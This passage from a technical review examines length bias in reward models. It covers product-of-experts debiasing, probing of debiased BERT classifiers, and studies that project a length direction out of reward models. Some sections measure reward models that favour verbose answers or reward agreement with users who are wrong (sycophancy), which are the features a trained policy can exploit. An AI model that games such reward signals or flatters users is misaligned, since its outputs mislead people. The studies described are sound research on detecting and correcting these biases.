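The two models' accuracies are within a percentage point of each other at every size. At 7.1 billion parameters, the bias-only model's accuracy is well above what length alone could plausibly achieve, so it must have learned something else about which replies people prefer. At 560 million, its accuracy is consistent with a model that uses only length, but also with a weak model that uses many features a little.

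The main model probably changed size along with the bias-only model, though the paper doesn't make this clear. If the main model had stayed at 7 billion parameters, pairing it with the 560-million-parameter bias-only model would have cut its accuracy to 57.1%, about ten points below an ordinary BLOOMZ reward model (66.9%). If it did change size, the table has no row for the combination that Shen and colleagues used in reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter main model with a 560-million-parameter bias-only model.

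A second set of results concerns the noise, but its row labels, "w/o PoE" and "w/o Input Noise", probably should have read "with". The first of these rows includes an accuracy for a bias-only model, which would not exist without a product of experts, and the accompanying text says that both components improved accuracy. If so, adding noise raised the main model's accuracy from 67.1% to 67.5% and lowered the bias-only model's from 66.7% to 66.6%. If the noise had erased everything except length, the bias-only model's accuracy should have fallen toward 58%. The reported figures match the 7.1-billion row above, so they too may describe a larger bias-only model than the one in the main experiment.

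Similar accuracy does not prove that two models learned the same thing, since they could be right about different pairs. A simple check would be to split the bias-only model's accuracy by whether the longer reply won. A model that always favored the longer reply would be right in every pair where that reply won and wrong in every pair where the shorter one did. Shen and colleagues do not report this split.

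They trained an Alpaca policy on the bias-only model's score, and the results fit poorly with a clean separation of length bias from the rest of the reward. The policy's replies averaged 684 characters on HH prompts, almost as long as the 689 from the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. But the debiased LLaMA reward model gave these replies a higher average score than those of the policy trained on a debiased reward model (2.93 against 2.85 on HH prompts, and 3.85 against 3.43 on rm-static). The debiased BLOOMZ reward model also scored the bias-only policy higher on rm-static, but scored it lower on HH.

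The more likely explanation seems to be that the debiased reward models still rewarded the features the bias-only model had learned to favor. The bias-only model may instead have learned real preferences, so that optimizing it improved the replies, but a separate reward model built on GPT-J scored the bias-only policy below even the starting model on both sets of prompts. This evidence comes from a single reward model, which may have biases of its own.

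### A rerun on a newer model

Li and colleagues retrained Shen's product-of-experts method as one of the baselines for their own, which penalizes information about length in the reward model's hidden states. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and about 80,000 preference pairs released with the Skywork reward models. On the RM-Bench benchmark, the Pearson correlation between reward and length was 0.533 for an ordinary reward model and 0.468 for their own method. The product-of-experts model's correlation was above 0.468, because theirs was the lowest of all the methods they tested.

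The training data makes this result hard to interpret. Preferred examples in the Skywork dataset average 623 tokens, including the prompt, while rejected ones average 707. If shorter responses also win most of the pairs, a bias-only model that learned from length would favor short answers, and subtracting its prediction would push the main model toward longer ones. The positive correlation on RM-Bench must have another source, such as the benchmark's own link between length and quality or a tendency that the reward model inherited from its pretrained backbone. Product-of-experts training can subtract only what the bias-only model learns from the preference labels, so it has no obvious way to correct either.

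Li and colleagues also trained policies with PPO. The table below compares the product-of-experts reward model with Skywork's released reward model, which is the same size and from the same model family. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a judge would prefer the policy's answers to GPT-4's if length gave neither an advantage.

| Starting policy | Reward model | Mean of nine benchmarks | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
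|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Product of experts | 63.1 | 26.6% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Skywork | 63.3 | 29.4% | 13.2% |
| OpenRLHF-Llama-3-8B-SFT | Product of experts | 57.9 | 7.1% | 3.3% |
| OpenRLHF-Llama-3-8B-SFT | Skywork | 56.9 | 10.2% | 3.9% |

A reward model that no longer used length as a shortcut should do relatively well once the comparison adjusts for length. The product-of-experts policies did worse than the Skywork ones with and without the adjustment, although the adjusted differences are small. Of the nine benchmarks, which cover skills such as math, coding and reading comprehension, each reward model did better on one.

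This comparison is weak evidence against the method, because it has no repeated runs and researchers have little reason to tune a rival baseline carefully. Li and colleagues also describe Shen's method as adding a second head that predicts a length score, so they may have tested something closer to that than to a separate small model with noisy inputs. The difference could matter a great deal, because jointly training a product of experts does not determine how the two models divide the length effect. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that methods of this kind usually have no theoretical guarantee of reducing the bias.

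### A text classifier from 2026

A recent result from natural language inference also looks modest at first. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) trained a 14-million-parameter classifier on Stanford Natural Language Inference, along with a bias-only model that received only the hypothesis. The classifier's predictions matched the bias-only model's on 49.85% of test examples after ordinary training and on 45.00% after debiasing. Its accuracy barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%.

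A drop of five points is larger than it sounds, because agreement cannot fall to zero in an accurate classifier. The bias-only model was right on 45.8% of the examples, and a perfect classifier would agree with it on exactly those. A classifier with 89% accuracy whose errors were unrelated to the bias-only model's would agree with it about 44% of the time, assuming that its errors split evenly between the two wrong labels. Agreement was about six points above that level after ordinary training and about one point above it after debiasing.

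Elsewhere in the paper, Mathew gives the bias-only model's accuracy as 57.7%. That cannot be right for the same test, because a classifier that errs on 10.9% of examples would have to agree with such a model at least 46.8% of the time.

The result is weaker evidence about products of experts than the title suggests. Mathew divides each example's loss by a power of the bias-only model's confidence, whether or not that model's prediction is correct, instead of adding the two models' logits. His method therefore gives less weight to examples on which the bias-only model is confidently wrong, whereas a true product of experts gives them the most weight.

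### Fitting the length bias directly

Zhao and colleagues avoid the question of what the bias-only model has learned by using a small network whose only input is the length of a response, so it can learn nothing about quality except what can be inferred from length. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train the small network to output a number that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward. Finally, they resume training the reward model with an added penalty on the correlation between its score and the small network's output. The two models take turns training, switching every eight steps.

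They found that reward rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, sometimes dipping slightly for the longest replies. Because this relationship is not linear, a single correlation coefficient or a fixed penalty per token would describe it poorly.

Zhao and colleagues did not rerun Shen's method, but they did report accuracy separately for pairs in which the preferred reply was longer and pairs in which it was shorter:

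| Backbone | Training | Preferred reply longer | Preferred reply shorter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 23.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 7.9 points |
| Gemma2-9B | Ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 33.2 points |
| Gemma2-9B | Bias fitting | 69.1% | 66.4% | 2.7 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, falling by 0.4 points for Qwen and rising by 0.9 for Gemma. When Zhao and colleagues used the new reward models to pick the best of eight replies, the average length of the chosen reply fell from 148 to 125 tokens for Qwen and from 179 to 123 for Gemma. Length-controlled win rates against the starting model rose by about four points for both.

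These changes are much larger than the correlations of Shen and colleagues suggest for a product of experts, though the models and measures differ. A gap of zero is not necessarily the right target. In the previous section's example of annotators who cared only about quality, an unbiased score would pick the winner in 95% of pairs where the longer response won and in 76% of pairs where the shorter one did. The score that wrongly penalized length would produce the same two figures, because its penalty was never large enough to reverse a ranking. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They write that it remains uncertain whether human preferences are independent of length, since people often want a more detailed answer and sometimes ask for one.

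## What did probing find in classifiers debiased this way?

The evidence that product-of-experts training leaves a bias in the representation comes from text classifiers. Mendelson and Belinkov found that debiasing BERT, a pretrained language model with 110 million parameters, can make the bias feature easier to extract. With product-of-experts training, the increase was sometimes large and sometimes negligible, and its cause is still unclear.

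### Setup and results

Mendelson and Belinkov fine-tuned BERT on three datasets. SNLI and MNLI contain premise–hypothesis pairs for natural language inference, while FEVER asks whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. They then probed the vector that BERT passes to its classification layer for three features:

- overlap, where the premise contains every word of the hypothesis
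- subsequence, where those words also appear in the premise in the same order
- negation, where the hypothesis or claim contains one of 27 negative words, such as "no" or "never"

In the training data, overlap and subsequence predict entailment, while negation predicts contradiction or refutation.

They compared products of experts with two other debiasing methods that use a bias-only model. Debiased focal loss gives less weight to examples that the bias-only model gets right, and confidence regularization trains the main model to imitate an ordinary classifier but with less confidence on those examples.

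The product of experts had three versions, each with a different bias-only model. In one, that model received only hand-chosen overlap features or, for negation, only the hypothesis or claim. In the other two, it was TinyBERT, a model with 4.4 million parameters, either frozen in advance or trained jointly with the main model. The table gives averages over five random seeds, with standard deviations for ordinary fine-tuning and ranges across the three versions for the product of experts.

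| Dataset | Feature | Compression, pretrained | Compression, ordinary | Compression, product of experts | Challenge accuracy, ordinary | Challenge accuracy, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Overlap | 1.9 | 3.2 ± 0.2 | 3.6–4.2 | 38.9% | 63.5–73.1% |
| MNLI | Subsequence | 1.9 | 3.2 ± 0.3 | 3.9–4.3 | 6.5% | 13.2–27.2% |
| MNLI | Negation | 1.6 | 2.4 ± 0.1 | 2.6–2.7 | 76.7% | 76.8–77.8% |
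| SNLI | Overlap | 2.2 | 4.6 ± 0.4 | 4.9–5.0 | 48.4% | 64.6–70.8% |
| SNLI | Subsequence | 2.2 | 5.4 ± 0.9 | 5.7–6.0 | 2.4% | 7.9–15.6% |
| SNLI | Negation | 2.0 | 3.5 ± 0.3 | 4.4–5.2 | 80.5% | 80.4–82.4% |
| FEVER | Negation | 1.6 | 3.0 ± 0.1 | 3.0–3.1 | 56.0% | 61.0–61.9% |

All 21 product-of-experts averages behind these ranges are above the ordinary baseline. The clearest increases are for overlap and subsequence on MNLI and for negation on SNLI, where compression grew by roughly 12% to 50%. Elsewhere it grew by 1% to 12%. On SNLI, the increases for overlap and subsequence are no larger than the baseline's standard deviation.

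The effect would have looked small if measured by probe accuracy. For overlap on MNLI, accuracy rose from 88.8% to at most 92.0%, or about 15 more correct answers on a test set of 464 examples.

### The outputs still follow the shortcut

For overlap and subsequence, the challenge accuracies come from HANS, a test set whose hypotheses reuse the premise's words. The table counts only pairs whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise, so a model that relies on the shortcut gets them wrong. On overlap, the MNLI models improved from 39% to between 64% and 73%. This is still close to random guessing, which would score about 67% because the usual scoring accepts two of the three labels, "neutral" and "contradiction". On subsequence, the debiased MNLI models got only 13% to 27% right.

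Jeon and colleagues report a product-of-experts model's results on both halves of HANS, the pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise and the pairs where it does not. On subsequence pairs, the model predicted entailment in 97% of cases where the hypothesis followed and 82% of cases where it did not. On overlap pairs, debiasing raised accuracy from 52.4% to 66.0% where the hypothesis did not follow, but lowered it from 99.5% to 90.2% where it did. The average of the two rose by only about two points, so much of the apparent gain came from predicting entailment less often.

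HANS may exaggerate how much a model relies on the shortcut. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) points out that HANS also requires grammatical knowledge that MNLI rarely exercises, such as how to interpret the passive voice. An ordinary BERT model got 12.9% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS right, but 82.5% of the non-entailed pairs with high overlap in MNLI. Low accuracy on HANS could therefore be partly due to unfamiliar sentences. Even so, the subsequence results are hard to explain if the model ignores the bias.

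### Does stronger debiasing make extraction easier?

Mendelson and Belinkov report that the more they pushed a model toward unbiased predictions, the more bias its representation encoded. As support, they correlate the gain in challenge accuracy with the gain in compression across debiased models. Six of the seven correlations are positive, ranging from 0.289 to 0.757. The exception is negation on MNLI (−0.257), where some models encoded the feature more accessibly without becoming more accurate on the challenge set.

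Each correlation covers only six to eight models, and none is statistically significant at the 5% level. That would require a correlation above 0.811 for six models, 0.754 for seven or 0.707 for eight. Overlap on SNLI comes close, at 0.752 over seven models. The correlations also pool models from all three debiasing methods. Among the three products of experts alone, the order of compression matches the order of challenge accuracy for overlap on MNLI but is the reverse of it on FEVER.

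A second result comes from varying the strength of debiasing, but with debiased focal loss rather than products of experts. This method multiplies each example's ordinary loss by (1 − p_b)^γ, where p_b is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct class. As Mendelson and Belinkov raised γ from 1 to 4 on MNLI, compression rose for both overlap and subsequence.

The two methods are closely related when there are two classes and the bias-only model is frozen. Let P again be the true probability of the first class and s the bias-only model's logit for it. Examples of the first class then have weight σ(−s)^γ and the others have weight σ(s)^γ. The ratio of these weights is e^(−γs), so the main model's optimum is

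m* = log(P / (1 − P)) − γs

At γ = 1, this is the same residual as in a product of experts. At γ = 2, which Mendelson and Belinkov used for most of their focal-loss models, the main model subtracts the bias-only logit twice. Their tasks have three classes, so the formula is not exact for them, but raising γ should still strengthen the correction. Training puts more pressure on the main model to encode a feature when the model has to subtract more of that feature's effect.

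This might also explain part of the correlation with challenge accuracy. The HANS figures cover only pairs where the shortcut fails, so a model that overcorrects against overlap looks more robust. A model must encode overlap to overcorrect against it.

### Replications

In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with BERT and a TinyBERT bias-only model. Their design is closest to the version Mendelson and Belinkov trained with a frozen TinyBERT. Each cell gives compression after ordinary fine-tuning, then after product-of-experts training.

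| Dataset | Feature | Mendelson and Belinkov | Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Overlap | 3.2 → 3.6 | 3.29 → 3.68 |
| MNLI | Subsequence | 3.2 → 3.9 | 3.21 → 3.82 |
| MNLI | Negation | 2.42 → 2.71 | 2.44 → 2.47 |
| SNLI | Overlap | 4.6 → 5.0 | 4.39 → 4.78 |
| SNLI | Subsequence | 5.4 → 6.0 | 5.10 → 5.14 |
| SNLI | Negation | 3.48 → 4.81 | 4.08 → 4.28 |
| FEVER | Negation | 2.97 → 3.12 | 2.57 → 2.77 |

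The effect has the same direction as in the original study in all seven rows, and its size is similar for overlap and subsequence on MNLI. But the largest effect in the original study, for negation on SNLI, shrinks from 38% to 5%, which is within the spread across seeds. Joshi and colleagues also found increases on MNLI with a bigger model, RoBERTa-large, from 3.5 to 4.2 for overlap and from 2.6 to 2.8 for negation. The increase therefore seems real but usually modest.

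Results for other kinds of bias are mixed. For gender, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) found in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* that one debiasing method roughly halved compression while another slightly raised it.

### Why the feature becomes easier to extract

Fine-tuning itself accounts for most of the increase in how easily the probe can extract the bias. With two equally common classes, the average number of bits needed to encode a label is 1 divided by the compression. For overlap on MNLI, this number falls from 0.53 in the pretrained model to 0.31 after ordinary fine-tuning, and to between 0.24 and 0.28 after product-of-experts training. In every row of the main results table, fine-tuning reduces it by more than twice as much as debiasing does.

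Joshi and colleagues explain why debiasing doesn't undo this. They call a feature necessary if changing it would usually change the correct label. From a sample of 20 examples, they estimated the probability of such a change at 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for punctuation. A model must take "not" into account to interpret a sentence correctly, even though it should not predict a contradiction from that word alone. Its representation will therefore contain combinations such as "not good", and a probe can recover the negation from them.

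They tested this idea on artificial symbol sequences. In one task, the label depended jointly on whether the first two symbols matched and whether a particular symbol was present. That symbol stayed easy to extract even when its presence alone did not correlate with the label. In another task, the label depended only on the first two symbols, and the irrelevant symbol became harder to extract as its correlation with the label weakened.

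Necessity explains why the feature persists, but not why it becomes easier to extract than before. One explanation is the residual: to subtract the effect of a feature, the main model has to encode it. As the earlier worked example showed, this need disappears when the feature is independent of everything else given the label. Joshi and colleagues created a feature that should come close to meeting this condition. They edited MNLI so that a quarter of the hypotheses ended in "!!", and 90% of those had the label "neutral". They then compared several training methods by compression:

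| Training | Overlap | Negation | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Subsampling | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Group-DRO | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |

Subsampling discards examples until the labels are equally common with and without the feature. Group-DRO gives extra weight to whichever combination of label and feature the model currently handles worst.

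Product-of-experts training raised compression for overlap and lowered it for punctuation, as the residual explanation predicts. But the drop for punctuation was tiny. Each label took 0.023 bits to encode, up from 0.021, and the probe still detected the marks with 99.9% accuracy. Training put little pressure on the main model to discard a feature it didn't need.

The subsampling results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Balancing the labels within each group divides a label's true probability by the probability that the feature alone would predict. At its optimum, a product of experts with a well-fitted bias-only model does the same. Both methods therefore train the main model toward the same target, which requires the feature to the same degree, yet subsampling barely changed compression for overlap. This may be because subsampling leaves less training data, and so less of the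 fine-tuning that makes these features accessible. The bias-only model may also have captured more than overlap.

Another explanation is that debiasing forces the model to work on harder examples, which strengthens many linguistic features and not just the biased one. Mendelson and Belinkov checked this by applying nine tasks from SentEval, a set of probing tasks for general sentence properties, to eight debiased MNLI models. They found that average compression rose slightly on every one. They describe the changes as subtle and generally within the standard deviations, and conclude that debiasing amplifies the bias feature far more than other linguistic information.

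Converting compression into bits makes the contrast less sharp. The table below includes the two-class SentEval tasks and the averages for overlap and subsequence across all eight debiased models that Mendelson and Belinkov tested for those features on MNLI.

| Property | Ordinary | Debiased average | Bits saved per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 3.2 | 4.3 | 0.08 |
| Subsequence | 3.2 | 4.3 | 0.08 |
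| Number of the subject | 1.83 | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| Number of the object | 1.77 | 1.86 | 0.03 |
| Tense | 2.38 | 2.52 | 0.02 |
| Swapped neighboring words | 1.61 | 1.67 | 0.02 |
| Swapped clauses | 1.48 | 1.50 | 0.01 |
| Replaced word | 1.44 | 1.45 | Under 0.01 |

Debiasing increased the accessibility of overlap and subsequence more than that of any general property, but the increase was only about twice that for subject number. The smaller product-of-experts effects, such as those for negation on MNLI and FEVER, are no bigger than some of these general changes. The control therefore supports a specific effect on overlap and subsequence, plus a general increase in accessibility that could account for much of the rest. Because the averages combine all three debiasing methods, they do not show how large the general increase is for products of experts alone.

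Sentence length is the SentEval task closest to the length bias of reward models, but its results are the least informative. Compression rose from 1.49 to 2.24, but the baseline had a standard deviation of 1.2. Length was easiest to extract from a BERT with random weights, at 3.0 compared with 2.19 for the pretrained model, so a network can evidently carry length information without any training.

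### Better outputs with lower compression

Lyu and colleagues developed a method that makes the bias feature harder to extract and still improves the outputs. They use the bias-only model to find training examples that it confidently gets wrong, since the usual shortcut fails on these. They then add a contrastive loss that acts directly on the representations. It pulls each example toward others from this set that have the same label but look least like it, and pushes it away from differently labeled examples that the bias-only model represents similarly.

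| Measure | Ordinary | Product of experts | Contrastive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, MNLI overlap | 3.29 | 3.68 | 2.79 |
| Compression, MNLI negation | 2.44 | 2.47 | 1.88 |
| Compression, SNLI negation | 4.08 | 4.28 | 2.25 |
| Accuracy, MNLI | 84.2% | 81.6% | 84.2% |
| Accuracy, HANS | 61.2% | 67.3% | 68.3% |

Compression fell on all seven of their probing tasks, while accuracy on HANS was slightly higher than with a product of experts. Outputs can therefore improve without the bias feature becoming easier for a probe to extract. Mendelson and Belinkov's own experiments also support this, since two of their debiased SNLI models scored better on HANS than the baseline despite lower compression for overlap and subsequence.

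The contrastive method is still far from erasing the bias. A probe detected overlap in its MNLI representations with 85% accuracy, and compression remained above the 1.9 that Mendelson and Belinkov measured in pretrained BERT.

### What a probe cannot show

A probe is a separate classifier trained on a model's representations, so it can find information that the model's own classification layer never uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) demonstrated this by filtering MNLI to keep only examples where the main verbs of the premise and hypothesis were both in the past tense. A model trained on this data could not use tense to tell the labels apart, but a probe recovered tense from one such model's representations with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of unfiltered data.

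Much of this information came from pretraining. When Ravichander and colleagues trained a similar model on the full dataset without pretrained word embeddings, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But pretraining was not the only source. In an artificial task where they inserted a letter into strings at random, the network still encoded whether the letter was present, even though the letter was noise. These were small recurrent networks, and the probes were nonlinear, so the exact figures may not carry over to BERT.

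*MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of document retrieval models, takes a more worrying view of extractability. It describes high compression as predictive of shortcut use and cites earlier work linking accessible gender information to gender bias in a model's outputs. The two views are compatible if compression rises with shortcut use among models trained in similar ways. That relationship might not hold between an ordinary model and a debiased one, because debiasing is designed to change how a feature relates to the output. In Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments, compression for overlap on MNLI rose while errors on the counterexamples fell.

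They write that greater extractability is not necessarily bad, since a model may need information about negation to generalize well. But they conclude that unbiased predictions are a poor guide to whether a representation is unbiased.

### Testing whether the model uses the feature

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and observe the output. For a linear output layer, they only need to check whether the feature's direction is perpendicular to the layer's weights, since changes along a perpendicular direction do not affect the output. This check does not cover earlier layers, which may already have used the feature to compute something else that the output layer uses.

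Joshi and colleagues instead measured how accuracy changed when they erased a feature. They started with models they had trained on subsampled data and repeatedly removed the directions that a linear classifier could use to detect the feature. Removing most of the overlap feature sharply reduced accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap, but removing punctuation had no significant effect on accuracy.

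Erasure can also destroy useful information that shares those directions. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, erased eight features from a movie-review classifier. Accuracy fell from 92% to 72%, even though none of the features had passed a direct test of whether removing the relevant words changed the predictions. A drop in accuracy after erasure is therefore weak evidence that a model relied on the erased feature itself.

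*Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026) amplifies the feature instead. Lu and Ji studied image classifiers with known shortcuts, such as identifying a bird by whether the background is land or water. Within each class, they found the direction that separates the two backgrounds, tripled each image's deviation from the class average along that direction, and passed the result to the model's original output layer. If the old errors return, the output layer is still sensitive to the shortcut direction.

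Before amplification, the mitigation methods had made little difference to how well a probe could identify the background. Within each class of bird, the probe's accuracy was 85.0% for an ordinary model and 84.6% on average for the seven mitigated ones. Yet the models' own accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background ranged from 12% for the ordinary model to 81% for the best mitigated one, in which only the output layer had been retrained. After amplification, models trained with methods adapted from machine unlearning often returned to the shortcut, while those with a retrained output layer or Group-DRO training were often more resistant, though not on every dataset. Lu and Ji did not test a product of experts, so it is unknown whether one would resist amplification.

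Intervening on the weights can also affect the earlier layers. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) decomposes the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights into components and discards the weakest ones. On a dataset of online comments, this reduced the measured effect of the shortcut by up to a factor of five while lowering accuracy by less than two percentage points. The improvement was smaller on MNLI and FEVER, two datasets where Mendelson and Belinkov had found that fine-tuning makes the bias features easier to extract.

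## Do reward models encode the biases they were trained to ignore?

No published study appears to have probed the representations of a reward model trained as a product of experts. Shen and colleagues tested theirs only through its scores and the policies trained on it, as did the team that later reran their method. Mendelson and Belinkov studied text classifiers, so any claim that their finding extends to reward models is an inference.

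The closest evidence comes from reward models whose developers addressed length bias by curating the preference data, not by product-of-experts debiasing. A linear classifier can predict verbosity almost perfectly from these models' representations, and their scores still depend on verbosity, often in the opposite direction from the original bias.

### Removing a length direction from five reward models

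Fein and colleagues studied three Skywork models that share a training pipeline but start from different base models, a model from AllenAI, and an older one built on DeBERTa. Skywork and AllenAI had trained their models on data curated to avoid a preference for verbose answers.

The experiment used the math solutions described earlier: a concise correct solution, a verbose rewriting of it, and an incorrect solution about as short as the concise one. For each reward model, Fein and colleagues averaged the last-layer representations of the verbose correct solutions, subtracted the average for the concise ones, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p along which the representation moves, on average, when a correct solution becomes more verbose. They then removed that direction from every representation, an operation called null-space projection:

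h′ = h − (p·h)p

Leaving out the constant, the new score is w·h′ = w·h − (w·p)(p·h). If the head's weights w are orthogonal to p, then w·p is zero and the projection does not change the score, however easily a probe can find verbosity in h. The projection therefore tests whether the score depends on p. It is also equivalent to keeping h and replacing w with w − (w·p)p. *HARVE* (2026), a method for editing reward models, uses the same linearity to treat removing a direction as a change to the head.

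It matters that p comes from averages rather than a trained classifier's weights. In an earlier toy example, the first coordinate of the representation was quality plus length, the second was length, and a head with weights (1, −1) gave a score that ignored length. Making a response longer moves this representation along (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the head's weights, so removing that direction correctly leaves the score unchanged. A linear probe for length would use the second coordinate, and removing that coordinate would make the score depend on length again.

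The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after the projection. The gap is the verbose figure minus the concise one.

| Reward model | Concise correct | Verbose correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | +34.2 → +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | −11.8 → −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | −13.9 → −3.1 |
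| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | −25.0 → −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | −7.5 → −5.5 |

DeBERTa's apparent skill on verbose solutions was entirely a preference for length. With the length direction projected out, it did slightly worse than chance on both verbose and concise solutions. The four newer models were less accurate when the correct solution was verbose. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 81% of the time when the correct solution was concise, but 56% of the time when it was verbose. Removing the length direction closed about three quarters of this gap in three of the four models and hardly affected their accuracy on concise solutions. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it closed about a quarter of the gap, and the change was not statistically significant.

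Part of this result follows from arithmetic. Because p is the difference between the two averages, removing it makes the average scores of verbose and concise solutions exactly equal on the data used to compute p. A linear head that scored the two differently on average must have had some weight along p. The experiment also shows that a single direction accounts for most of the gap in four of the five models, and that removing it barely affects the models' ability to recognize correct concise solutions, neither of which arithmetic guarantees.

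The direction also generalized beyond math problems. On RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark for reward models, removing it lowered average accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.3%. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, the rank correlation between score and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44. The projection had removed a penalty on long answers, but a developer who judged it by this correlation would conclude that it had made the bias worse.

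The verbose rewriting also lowers a solution's information density, so p may represent density or style as much as length, and the projection cannot separate the three.

### How much of the feature one direction contains

In an appendix, Fein and colleagues measured what the models encode separately from what they use. They trained a logistic regression on each model's representations to distinguish verbose solutions from concise ones, then projected out the direction it found and trained a second classifier on what remained. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen verbose solution above a randomly chosen concise one, which is 0.5 at chance.

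| Reward model | AUC for length, first classifier | AUC for length, second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.000 | 0.770 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 1.000 | 0.655 |
| DeBERTa | 0.837 | 0.608 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.999 | 0.587 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.996 | 0.509 |

The curated data did not erase length information from the four newer models. Length was hardest to decode from DeBERTa, the model with the strongest preference for long answers. But DeBERTa is an older model with a different architecture, and nobody measured the newer models' backbones before preference training, so this comparison does not show that curation made length more accessible.

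Skywork-Llama-8B is the closest published example of a reward model that encodes length without using it much. A classifier separated verbose from concise solutions almost perfectly, but removing the average verbosity direction barely changed the model's rankings and left a gap of 5.5 points. Because removing that direction equalizes the average scores, the remaining gap probably reflects something other than a uniform penalty, such as greater variation in how the model scores long solutions.

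A second-round AUC near 0.5 means that a new linear classifier predicts length about as well as chance. The model could still encode length nonlinearly. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the new classifier still reached an AUC of 0.770, so this model seems to spread length over several directions.

### Biases that resisted removal

Fein and colleagues applied the same two tests to other biases. They sorted the biases into low-complexity ones, which a linear correction can reduce, and high-complexity ones, which it cannot. The AUC columns give the range across the five models.

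| Bias | First AUC | Second AUC | Effect of removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.837–1.000 | 0.509–0.770 | Gap narrowed in all five models |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.812–1.000 | 0.516–0.561 | Average penalty nearly disappeared |
| Answer position | 0.642–0.935 | 0.511–0.539 | Large for DeBERTa, mixed for the others |
| Sycophancy | 0.491–0.771 | 0.378–0.534 | Useful agreement fell as well |
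| Model style | 0.659–0.850 | 0.534–0.621 | Not reported |

The projection most clearly reduced the bias against expressed uncertainty. Before the projection, starting a correct answer with an admission of doubt lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Afterward, the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points for every model.

Sycophancy was much harder to correct. Fein and colleagues told the reward model which answer the user favored. They measured harmful agreement, which is how often the model accepted a wrong suggestion on questions it could otherwise answer, and helpful agreement, which is how often it accepted a correct suggestion on questions it otherwise got wrong. They removed the direction that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on BigBench questions, this cut harmful agreement from 36.5% to 16.0%, but also cut helpful agreement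 from 57.0% to 16.8%. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on math questions, harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

The AUC for sycophancy helps explain why. It measures how well a classifier distinguishes agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one, and in most of the models it was only a little better than chance. If the representation encodes both kinds of agreement in the same way, removing the direction affects both.

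The case for calling model style a high-complexity bias is weaker. Fein and colleagues found that rewards correlate (up to 0.37) with how typical a response is of a particular language model's writing. They write that removing one direction does not capture this feature. But in their figures, the second classifier did no better on style than on length, and they don't report removing the style direction and measuring the effect on rewards.

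Length is therefore among the easier cases, at least on math problems where correctness is clear. On open-ended questions, a longer answer may be better because it covers more, so a length direction could be as entangled with quality as agreement is.

### Comparing the score head with the feature

If encoding and use are separate, reward models should differ in how closely the head's weights align with a verbosity direction. In *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, Nadaf (2026) measured this alignment for two 8-billion-parameter models. The cosine between the head and the verbosity direction was 0.323 for an earlier Skywork model and −0.052 for ArmoRM, which combines 19 objectives. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so the Skywork figure is very unlikely to be due to chance.

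It is less clear what that figure measures. In the same Skywork model, the directions for confidence and hedging both align positively with the head, at 0.261 and 0.245, although confidence and hedging are near opposites. The alignments for all six directions Nadaf extracted are between 0.245 and 0.340, which suggests that the directions share a component unrelated to their labels. In a separate test with only three pairs of responses, the model penalized length. Nadaf cautions that the samples are small and that the default tests are only a diagnostic.

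*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a developer can change how a score uses a feature without changing the representation. Liu and colleagues froze five reward models and trained an encoder on the difference between the representations of preferred and rejected responses. They trained one coordinate of the encoder's output to track length, another to track confidence, and so on. On held-out data, the average correlation between a coordinate and its attribute was 0.55. An encoder trained without this supervision reached only 0.26, even when they picked the best-matching coordinate for each attribute.

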